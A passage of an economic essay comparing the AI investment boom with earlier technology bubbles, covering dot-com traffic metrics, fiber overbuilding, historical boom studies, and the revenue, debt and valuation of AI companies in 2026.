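Internet companies in the late 1990s could count their visitors and page views, and outside firms measured both. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, an index of 400 dot-com stocks rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% of its value in nine months. In February 2000, investors valued a Yahoo customer at three times as much as an Amazon customer. They reasoned that online advertising, Yahoo's business, would have higher margins than retail.

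In *The Eyeballs Have It*, Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000) tested whether counts of visitors and page views mattered to the share prices of about 60 internet companies in late 1998 and 1999. They found no significant positive link between a company's net income and its share price, which is not surprising when nearly all of them were losing money. Companies with higher gross profit, meaning sales minus the direct cost of what they sold, did have higher share prices. So did companies with more visitors and page views, even after allowing for the financial figures.

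Demers and Lev (2001), in *A Rude Awakening*, reduced a large set of web traffic figures for companies serving consumers to three qualities: how many people a site reached, how long they stayed, and how loyally they returned. Reach and length of stay were linked to share prices in 1999, before the crash, and still were after it in 2000, when many analysts had stopped talking about web traffic.

These results show that investors looked at visitor numbers, but not that they were right to do so. The market values each of the three made-up companies below strictly by its number of visitors.

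| Company | Visitors | Value in 1999, at $500 a visitor | Value in 2000, at $100 a visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 million | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| B | 5 million | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| C | 10 million | $5.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

Visitor numbers explain every difference in value between the companies in both years. An investor who bought any of them in 1999 lost 80%. A statistical test that compares companies at one moment shows which are worth more, but not whether $500 is a sensible price per visitor.

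A count can predict returns only if other investors give it too little attention. If everyone already pays $500 per visitor, knowing that company C has ten million visitors doesn't help a buyer. A useful forecast would estimate whether a visitor is worth $500, which depends on how much a visitor will spend and what it costs to serve one.

#### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

Telephone and data companies laid long-distance fiber-optic cable in the same years, and their count was internet traffic. Executives of WorldCom, which owned the large internet carrier UUNET, told audiences for years that this traffic was doubling every 100 days. One of them, Mike O'Dell, was still making the claim in May 2000. He and his colleague John Sidgmore predicted that traffic would grow at least a millionfold in the next five years.

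Internet traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year, or a millionfold in about five and a half years. A simple calculation would have raised doubts about that rate. If an average user in 2000 sent and received one megabyte a day, a millionfold increase would bring that to a terabyte a day, enough to fill more than 200 DVDs. Even if the number of users also grew tenfold, each would have to send and receive over 20 DVDs of data daily.

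Measurements from the time suggest that traffic was roughly doubling each year, which is still extraordinarily fast. Over five years, though, that comes to a factor of 32. A network whose owners had planned for a million would stand almost empty. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new American long-distance fiber networks on the order of $100 billion, and calls them one of the two largest real investment disasters of the internet bubble. (The other was what European phone companies paid governments for mobile spectrum.)

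The investment would have been risky even if the traffic had been counted correctly, because several companies were laying cable between the same cities and each planned for a large share of the traffic. Competing British railways had similarly all claimed the same coach passengers. Carriers also had an incentive to cut prices once their cable was in the ground, as the American railroads did after 1873.

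### Technologies with and without bubbles

Researchers tend to study famous crashes, which is a poor way to find out what causes them. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare it to studying the diets of horses that won the Triple Crown. Learning that the winners ate a lot of oats is only interesting if the losers ate something else. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore collected cases in which a technology set off a boom and bust and cases in which it could have but did not.

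They took their cases from existing lists of economically important innovations in the literature on long waves of economic growth. The main sample has 58 technologies that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They developed their explanation using those, then tested it unchanged on 30 more recent ones, including the internet, laparoscopic surgery and liquid crystal displays, so some descriptions of the book give the total as 58 technologies and others as 88.

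Some of these technologies had booms and others did not. Polyester and the laser, for example, both became important without a boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four things that make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology, or which companies will.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology.
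- There is a good story about the technology's future that many people share.
- Novice investors can easily buy in.

Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that doubt about profits attracts investment because it lets different investors believe different stories, so money flows into every part of an industry at once. In radio, people could bet on broadcasting, receivers or transmitting equipment. By contrast, when the Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents, it settled who would profit, and other inventors' ventures lost much of their appeal.

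A single event can lead people to agree on a story about a new technology. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public for the first time. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended interest in airships. Agreement is also more likely when ordinary people can see what the technology does, which was easier with human flight than with Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic.

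#### Electric light in Cleveland and London

Electric arc lighting is the best illustration, because the technology was the same in two places. In April 1879, Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps, and newspapers reported it widely. Rich local businessmen who knew Brush financed his company. They mostly held on to their shares, and Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900. Perhaps forty dubious promoters tried to raise money for electric lighting there, but there is little evidence that they raised much.

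The company that brought Brush's lamps to Britain sold the rights for particular areas to smaller companies, which became known as "little Brushes". In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorized capital. In mid-May, shares in the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute much of the difference to the rules for trading shares. Traders in London settled their trades every two weeks, so they could buy shares they could not afford and sell them before payment was due. New York required settlement the next day and listed fewer small companies. British newspapers also wrote about electric light as an investment, while American ones wrote mainly about the wonder of it. The comparison is persuasive, but London and Cleveland differed in many other ways, and comparing only two cities can't rule out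 those differences as explanations.

#### A problem with the definition

Goldfarb and Kirsch list novice investors and stories among their four causes of bubbles, but they also include both in their definition of a bubble. Their finding about these two causes is therefore partly true by definition.

Comparing booms with technologies that had no boom helps test whether novices and exciting stories make a boom and bust of any kind more likely, but hindsight could still bias the comparison. Someone who reads old newspapers knowing that aviation shares crashed may notice the exciting stories about aviation and overlook equally exciting ones about something else. Fixing the explanation before looking at the 30 newer technologies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because everyone already knew what had happened to the internet.

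Their evidence on novices in the dot-com years avoids this problem because it consists of counts of investors. Investors in business for less than five years made 10% of venture capital investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000. Customers of the cheap online broker E*Trade were more than seven times as likely to buy shares with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch.

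### How prices can crash without foolish investors

Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge a rival account, in which great uncertainty makes high prices reasonable. A share's price can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a small chance of huge success can make the share worth a lot. Pástor and Veronesi's model of rational booms, introduced in the opening section, relies partly on this effect.

Under the formula for valuing a steadily growing company, uncertainty about growth can raise the price. Take a company that pays out 60% of its earnings to investors who require a 9% return. If they are certain that it will grow 5% a year, it is worth 15 times the coming year's earnings. If they think 3% and 7% growth are equally likely, it is worth 10 times earnings in one case and 30 in the other, an average of 20. The uncertainty raises the price by a third, even though the average growth rate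 is still 5%.

The rest of the boom and bust can be followed in a simplified version of the model, with invented numbers.

| Stage | Expected growth | Return investors require | Price as a multiple of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is new and small | 3% or 7%, equally likely | 9% | 20 |
| Good news arrives | 7%, with one chance in ten of 3% | 9% | 28 |
| The whole economy adopts it | 7%, with one chance in ten of 3% | 11% | 14 |

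The price halves between the second row and the third, though nobody's opinion of the technology has changed. It falls because investors require a higher return once a failure would hurt the whole economy. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, this happens gradually as adoption becomes more likely.

American railroad stocks before the Civil War fit this account, but the British mania doesn't fit it well. In the third row of the table, the company's earnings match expectations, whereas the York and North Midland's earnings and dividends collapsed. RCA's profit also collapsed after 1929, though the Depression was a major cause. A rise in the required return might explain part of a fall in share prices, but it doesn't explain why income fell short of expectations.

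Researchers who want to separate the two explanations should therefore compare revenue and profit after the crash with the forecasts. If the results were close to forecast, a change in required returns becomes a plausible explanation. If they were half the forecast, as on the British railway lines that opened after 1845, investors or their advisers overestimated income, whether or not it was foolish to believe the forecasts.

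### Two samples from 2026

Two much-quoted studies from the end of November and start of December 2026 compare the AI boom with many earlier ones. Their results sound like odds, so the choice of cases matters a good deal.

#### Gildea's 200 buildouts

William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found that about 200 had a boom that required a physical buildout, such as track, cable or power stations. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of those booms ended in a bust, and that share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Its examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

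The sample is far larger than Goldfarb and Kirsch's, and limiting it to buildouts makes sense because companies that borrow to build have fixed bills to pay when revenue disappoints. But the three-in-four figure covers only technologies that had already had a boom, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of important technologies that need heavy construction end in a crash. It also doesn't give the odds of a crash for the 600 or so technologies with no such buildout. Those odds would have to be lower for construction to be the cause.

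Warren and Gildea's article doesn't define a bust, and the median fall of 58% depends heavily on the definition. If a researcher counts only falls of 40% or more, the median must be at least 40%, whatever the technology. Measuring from the highest price also guarantees a fall, since every share is worth less after its peak. To know whether 58% is unusual, one would have to measure ordinary shares from their own peaks in the same way.

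The 200 booms are probably not independent, because a panic or recession can bring down several industries in the same year, as in 1873 and 1929. Bicycle makers, which sold a finished product from factories, also seem rather different from a railroad, which must build hundreds of miles of track before it earns anything. An investor would do better to use the dozen booms most like the one in question than the average of all 200, though a dozen would give much less precise odds.

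Warren and Gildea note that AI resembles the past busts in having pure-play shares and a lot of outside money, much of it debt, but differs in already having paying customers. They do not simply apply the average to AI.

#### Deutsche Bank's 19 technologies

Analysts at Deutsche Bank studied a smaller group of 19 technologies over more than 200 years, including railroads, electricity and semiconductors, and looked at five market signals that had come before sharp falls. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, an article for the German financial magazine *Börse Online*, quotes them as finding that AI shows three of the five. They say that steep falls have historically been more likely when more signals were present, but that history does not necessarily point to an imminent one.

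Deutsche Bank's three warning signals for AI shares are very strong performance, high valuations and a market concentrated in a few companies. *德银警示：AI股票三大信号已亮红灯 回调风险逼近*, published by the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026), reports that leading AI shares had doubled in two years, far outpacing the market. AI-related companies made up about 30% of the value of the 100 largest American companies, a concentration exceeded only in the railroad era.

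A single rise in prices can set off all three warnings (a strong run, a more concentrated market and a higher valuation), so they are not independent. Suppose a sector makes up 18% of the market, then doubles in price over two years while everything else rises 20%. Its share of the market is now 27%. If its earnings grew by 40% over the same period, its price-earnings ratio has also risen by 43%. Analysts who count these as three separate signals will overstate the danger.

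The choice of 19 technologies is also somewhat suspect, because they are general-purpose technologies, which change much of the economy and are mostly recognized in hindsight. With so few cases and five signals, some pattern is likely to turn up by chance. It would help to know how often the signals appeared without a crash, since a signal that is nearly always present during a boom doesn't help predict when the boom will end.

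According to 中财网, the study also found that technologies based on computing, as AI is, peaked relative to the rest of the market about 5.4 years after launch on average. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 puts the peak in the spring of 2028. But AI's launch could also be dated to 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Counting from that year would have put the peak at about the time ChatGPT came out, before AI shares had made most of their gains.

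## Counts used to value artificial intelligence

Averages from past booms give only a rough idea of when AI shares might fall, and the industry's own figures are a better place to look. AI companies report revenue, but they and their suppliers also publish or inspire many counts:

- OpenAI, which makes the ChatGPT chatbot, said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that 1.2 billion people use its products each week.
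- By late October, Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Bloomberg compiled the figure, and The Next Web reported it in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).
- Companies measure data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, by the electricity they can draw. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, expects American projects to add 183 gigawatts (GW) by 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put existing capacity at about 50 GW.
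- A campus that draws a fifth of a gigawatt holds about 1,170 racks of 72 AI chips, or 84,000 chips. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed about $161 billion to equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).
- Companies also count tokens, the units of text that models read or write. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that the industry's output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,500% in 2025.

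The $3 trillion includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not a forecast of next year's spending. Adding one company's commitments to another's can also count the same spending twice. For example, Anthropic has promised Google about $111 billion for computing, and Google will use such payments to pay for data centers that are in its own total.

### Revenue per user

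OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, it takes in about $33 a year per weekly user, while Netflix took in $113 per subscriber in Damodaran's comparison. The average for ordinary ChatGPT users must be lower than $33, because OpenAI also sells to businesses.

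Anthropic took in $17 billion in the same quarter, according to its filing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had 11,900 business customers who paid more than $100,000 a year (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). OpenAI's 1.2 billion users alone would not have suggested that Anthropic took in 70% more. Anthropic's dependence on large customers is also a risk, since two of them accounted for nearly a quarter of its revenue.

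OpenAI was raising money in November at a value of $1.25 trillion, or about $1,040 for each weekly user. Its revenue growth has been too uneven to justify that value easily. At the end of November, its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, the same pace as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two flat months followed a quarter of 50% growth, which shows how quickly the pace can change, though two months are too few to establish a trend.

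### Tokens, prices and running costs

Tokens are AI's closest equivalent to tons of freight, and their price is falling too. Suppose a customer uses ten times as many tokens as last year. Their bill doubles if the price per token has dropped by 80%, but halves if it has dropped by 95%.

The Bank of Canada paper's 2,500% growth figure means that output grew 26-fold in a year. If the industry's revenue had tripled over the same period, as OpenAI's nearly did over a later period, the price of output of the same quality would have fallen by almost 90%. Much of that drop would not necessarily hurt sellers, because better chips and more efficient models also cut their costs.

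According to Anthropic's accounts, price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because use increased. The lower prices therefore cost Anthropic about a tenth of its growth, a much milder effect than railroads experienced when freight rates collapsed in the 1870s. The effect may grow, since OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively.

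Running costs are harder to judge. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in about $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. These figures count against the economist Storm's prediction, in a working paper, that the cost of running AI models will keep rising faster than revenue. Storm also argues that building ever larger models must fail, but the models' progress in 2026 has made that argument out of date.

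In the next quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, partly because it had to buy expensive computing on short contracts and partly because of a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge and stock-based pay, it made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". OpenAI doesn't expect a profit until 2029 or 2030, when it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, four times its current pace.

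Some token use also reflects enthusiasm more than value. A Morningstar column describes leaderboards at Meta and Amazon that encouraged "token-maxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. It also reports that customers are now setting budgets. An employee who uses a million tokens to climb a leaderboard adds to Anthropic's revenue this quarter, but the employer has little reason to keep paying for that use.

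### How long the equipment lasts

Railroads had to replace worn rails and ties, but their embankments, bridges and tunnels lasted for generations. Most of the money in an AI campus goes into computing equipment, which doesn't last nearly as long. It loses value as better chips arrive, often before it wears out. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, with roughly $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power supply.

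The table shows how much a 1 GW campus must earn each year, after running costs, to pay back its cost with an 8% return. The calculation uses a 30-year life for the buildings and power supply and illustrative lifetimes for the equipment.

| Life of the computing equipment | Income needed each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.0 billion |
| 5 years | $8.2 billion |
| 8 years | $6.0 billion |
| 30 years, like the buildings | $3.6 billion |

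With five-year equipment, the campus must earn more than twice as much each year as an equally expensive project that lasts 30 years, a difference that a count of gigawatts does not reflect.

Old chips can still earn good money while computing is scarce. Anthropic says it currently pays significantly more for computing on short contracts than on long ones, which suggests that owners of spare capacity can charge a lot. But newer chips may do more work for the same money, and once there is enough capacity, their owners can sell the same work for less. Owners of old chips then have to match that price or leave the chips idle.

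This weakens the usual consolation that what a boom builds remains useful after its investors lose their money. A buyer of a bankrupt data center in 2030 would get a building and a valuable power connection, but the chips might already be out of date.

#### Adding up the whole buildout

Odlyzko checked the British railway forecasts by comparing their total for all lines with the traffic available, and the same check can be applied to data centers. If each gigawatt of 183 GW of new capacity had to earn $8.2 billion a year after running costs, owners would need about $1.5 trillion a year in total. The investor Tunguz reaches a similar figure by a different method, in which revenue must grow 55% a year, from about $150 billion today to $1.35 trillion in five years. That would nearly match the world's current spending on business software, about $1.4 trillion.

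The fast growth of cloud companies, which rent out computing, makes this more plausible. Tunguz gives yearly growth of 37% for Amazon's cloud business, 43% for Microsoft's and 82% for Google's. Only Google's rate is above 55%, though all three are rising, and the figures cover entire cloud businesses, not just AI. Shortages of power, chips or permits could also keep construction far below 183 GW, which would reduce the income the industry needs and raise the value of existing data centers.

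### Debt and promises to pay

Until recently, the best argument that AI differed from the railroads was that rich companies were paying for it out of profits. Capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. The bond investor PIMCO's estimate is slightly lower, at 94% of operating cash flow.

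Alphabet had $9.1 billion less than it needed for its capital spending in the third quarter. Amazon fell short by $42.4 billion over twelve months, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over in the quarter. According to Global Rift, the five companies borrowed $326 billion in 2026, which is three times as much as the year before and about 40% of their expected capital spending. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, describes the same shift from cash flow to debt.

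An investor who looks only at the companies' reported debt might miss their other obligations. Meta's Hyperion data center is the clearest example. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion at 6.58% interest. Lenders therefore supplied about 90% of the $30 billion cost. Meta has agreed to rent the campus for five four-year periods, from 2029 to 2049, but can leave at the end of each one. If it leaves and the campus sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

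Hyperion's lenders are much safer than Jay Cooke's bondholders were, because Meta can pay them even if the campus earns nothing. They also seem to have paid mainly for the long-lived part of the campus, which excludes the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that two gigawatts of capacity would cost $82 billion with chips and about $26 billion without them. Meta's shareholders carry the risk instead, but the company's reported debt doesn't include it, because accounting rules let Meta leave out both the future rent and the guarantee. The credit rating agency Moody's counts $970 billion of lease commitments at the big technology companies, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

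Anthropic has less conventional debt, but its computing contracts work much like a railroad's fixed interest payments. Its commitments come to $895.4 billion, including about $630 billion in computing deals, and it must pay for roughly 70% of those deals whether or not it uses the capacity. About half of the $895.4 billion falls due by 2030, or very roughly $105 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue at an annual rate of $68 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its initial public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion. It can therefore cover a shortfall for a few years, but it can't cut most of these costs if it loses its customers.

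### Comparisons with the railroads

In 2026, several economists and historians compared AI spending with spending during the railroad boom, each as a share of the economy. The last row shows Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for AI, and the figures for the earlier booms come from the March draft.

| Boom | Years | Average share of U.S. GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
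| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centers and power (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

The AI figure depends on about $10.3 trillion of investment, most of which has not happened. The March draft projected 2.8%, so the projection rose by almost a third in under six months. The railroad figure is a 25-year average that includes the slumps between building booms. The historian Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, says railroad spending averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and peaked at nearly 5% in the early 1870s. If companies build everything they have planned, AI spending will be larger than the railroads' average and smaller than their peak.

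A Washington Times column (2026) also compared AI to the railroads, but drew the opposite conclusion. It put AI spending by five companies at 2.5% of GDP, close to the level of the 1850s railroad boom, and argued that this is "not excessive" because such investments made America great. But the railroads' benefit to the country is not evidence about returns to investors, which were much lower for many lines. Ahamed's comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because a share of GDP measures how much money people could lose but doesn't measure the likelihood of a loss.

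These percentages also include what the five companies spend on data centers abroad, and much of their spending has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a narrower measure that counts American data center construction, networking equipment, and computer spending above its earlier trend.

Ahamed's stronger argument concerns incentives and credit. Each company may know that the industry is building too much, but the prize for winning is so large that none wants to slow down. As the companies run out of their own money, they depend on lenders who can change their minds. In the early 1870s, war between France and Prussia cooled European demand for American railroad bonds, and by early 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million of the $100 million he had promised. (A print dealer's figure of $30 million by the end of 1871 is hard to square with this.)

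In June, Ahamed thought one of the AI startups might run out of money because war in the Middle East had made credit more expensive. In November, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history. Ahamed's concern was reasonable, since credit can become scarce within weeks, but investors were still willing to pay.

### Whether revenue is keeping up

The main difference from the Northern Pacific is that AI already has customers. Warren and Gildea estimate in the newsletter Exponential View that revenue from AI infrastructure is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. Anthropic's revenue was about $400 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

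Part of the 143% may come from investors' money, though. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion, and much of its spending goes to cloud companies, which count the payments as revenue. To that extent, buyers of OpenAI's shares are paying for the data centers, much as later buyers of Northern Pacific bonds paid the interest on earlier ones.

The 143% also leaves out the data centers that companies have committed to build. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover those due over the next two years. If today's yearly cost is $100 and revenue is $143, two years of that growth would bring revenue to about $385. This implies that the yearly cost would rise to about the same amount, nearly four times today's. The table shows the effect of slower growth if companies still built everything.

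| Revenue growth a year | Revenue after two years | Share of the yearly cost covered |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | $385 | 100% |
| 50% | $322 | 84% |
| 40% | $280 | 73% |
| 20% | $206 | 54% |

AI revenue could grow by 40% a year, faster than almost any industry of its size, and still leave more than a quarter of the cost uncovered. But 64% a year is only about 13% a quarter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter alone. Companies can also cancel undelivered chip orders, so they would not have to build everything if growth slowed. Canceling would protect the buyers but hurt shareholders of chipmakers, whose sales forecasts include those orders.

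The Irish economist FitzGerald (2026), in *I’ve done some sums and concluded many AI investors could lose their shirts*, finds it hard to see how AI can deliver a return. Customers' results give this view some support. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. If most customers see no gain in profit, some will eventually spend less. But companies often take years to reorganize around a new technology, so buyers who see no effect on profit yet may still have good reasons to keep spending.

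#### What Anthropic's share price requires

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, November 19, at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated a sale price of $70 to $78. No count of chips, users or tokens changed by 25% in those two days, so most of the gap between the estimate and the closing price came from people's willingness to pay more for the same business.

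Anthropic's price was 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. RCA's peak price in September 1929 was about 7 times its 1928 gross income. But Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, while RCA's gross income took three years to double.

Anthropic's price can be tested with the same calculation as RCA's. A buyer who wants 10% a year for ten years, with no dividends, needs the company to be worth about $4.6 trillion at the end. If its shares then sell for 25 times earnings, it must earn about $183 billion a year. With a profit margin of 25%, it needs $730 billion of revenue, which means growing 27% a year. At 15 times earnings, it needs $1.2 trillion of revenue and growth of 33% a year.

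A company that has just grown twelvefold could manage this, and buyers may reasonably see the price as a bet on a small chance of something far larger. However, the calculation is generous because it assumes that Anthropic will sell no more shares and will earn a 25% margin after all costs and taxes. Its 15% margin in the third quarter left out stock-based pay.

### Ability, economic change and profit

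People who argue about an AI bubble often mix up whether AI works, whether it will change the economy, and whether today's shareholders will make money, though the evidence on each is different.

AI often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The argument that AI shares will fall because the technology doesn't work is outdated.

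AI's effect on the whole economy is less clear. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs of broad change in national output and employment, and the real effects were concentrated in certain areas. Other estimates cover the building of data centers rather than their use. AI News (2026) reports a White House paper that credits AI investment with raising GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025 and compares it with railway investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, puts the effect of data center building so far at only about 0.3%, because companies spend most of the money on imports, which GDP leaves out.

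In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate how large an economic boom would justify the big technology companies' investment in AI. They note that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match that investment. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030, which could mean anything from a modest improvement to a transformation. The method assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, so it can't test whether they are.

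Even if AI transforms the economy, shareholders might not profit. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how factories gained greatly from electricity while utilities sold it at regulated rates. Utilities charged by the kilowatt-hour and could not take a share of the factories' gains. Railroads were in much the same position with farmers, whose land rose in value when a line arrived.

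AI companies have more freedom to set prices than utilities had, so competition may matter more than regulation. Suppose an AI system saves a business $10 million a year and costs $1 million a year to run. A single supplier could charge almost $10 million and keep nearly all of the $9 million gain. If three suppliers offer equally good systems, each will undercut the others until the price is close to $1 million. The economy gains $9 million in both cases, but in the second almost all of it goes to the business rather than to the suppliers' shareholders.
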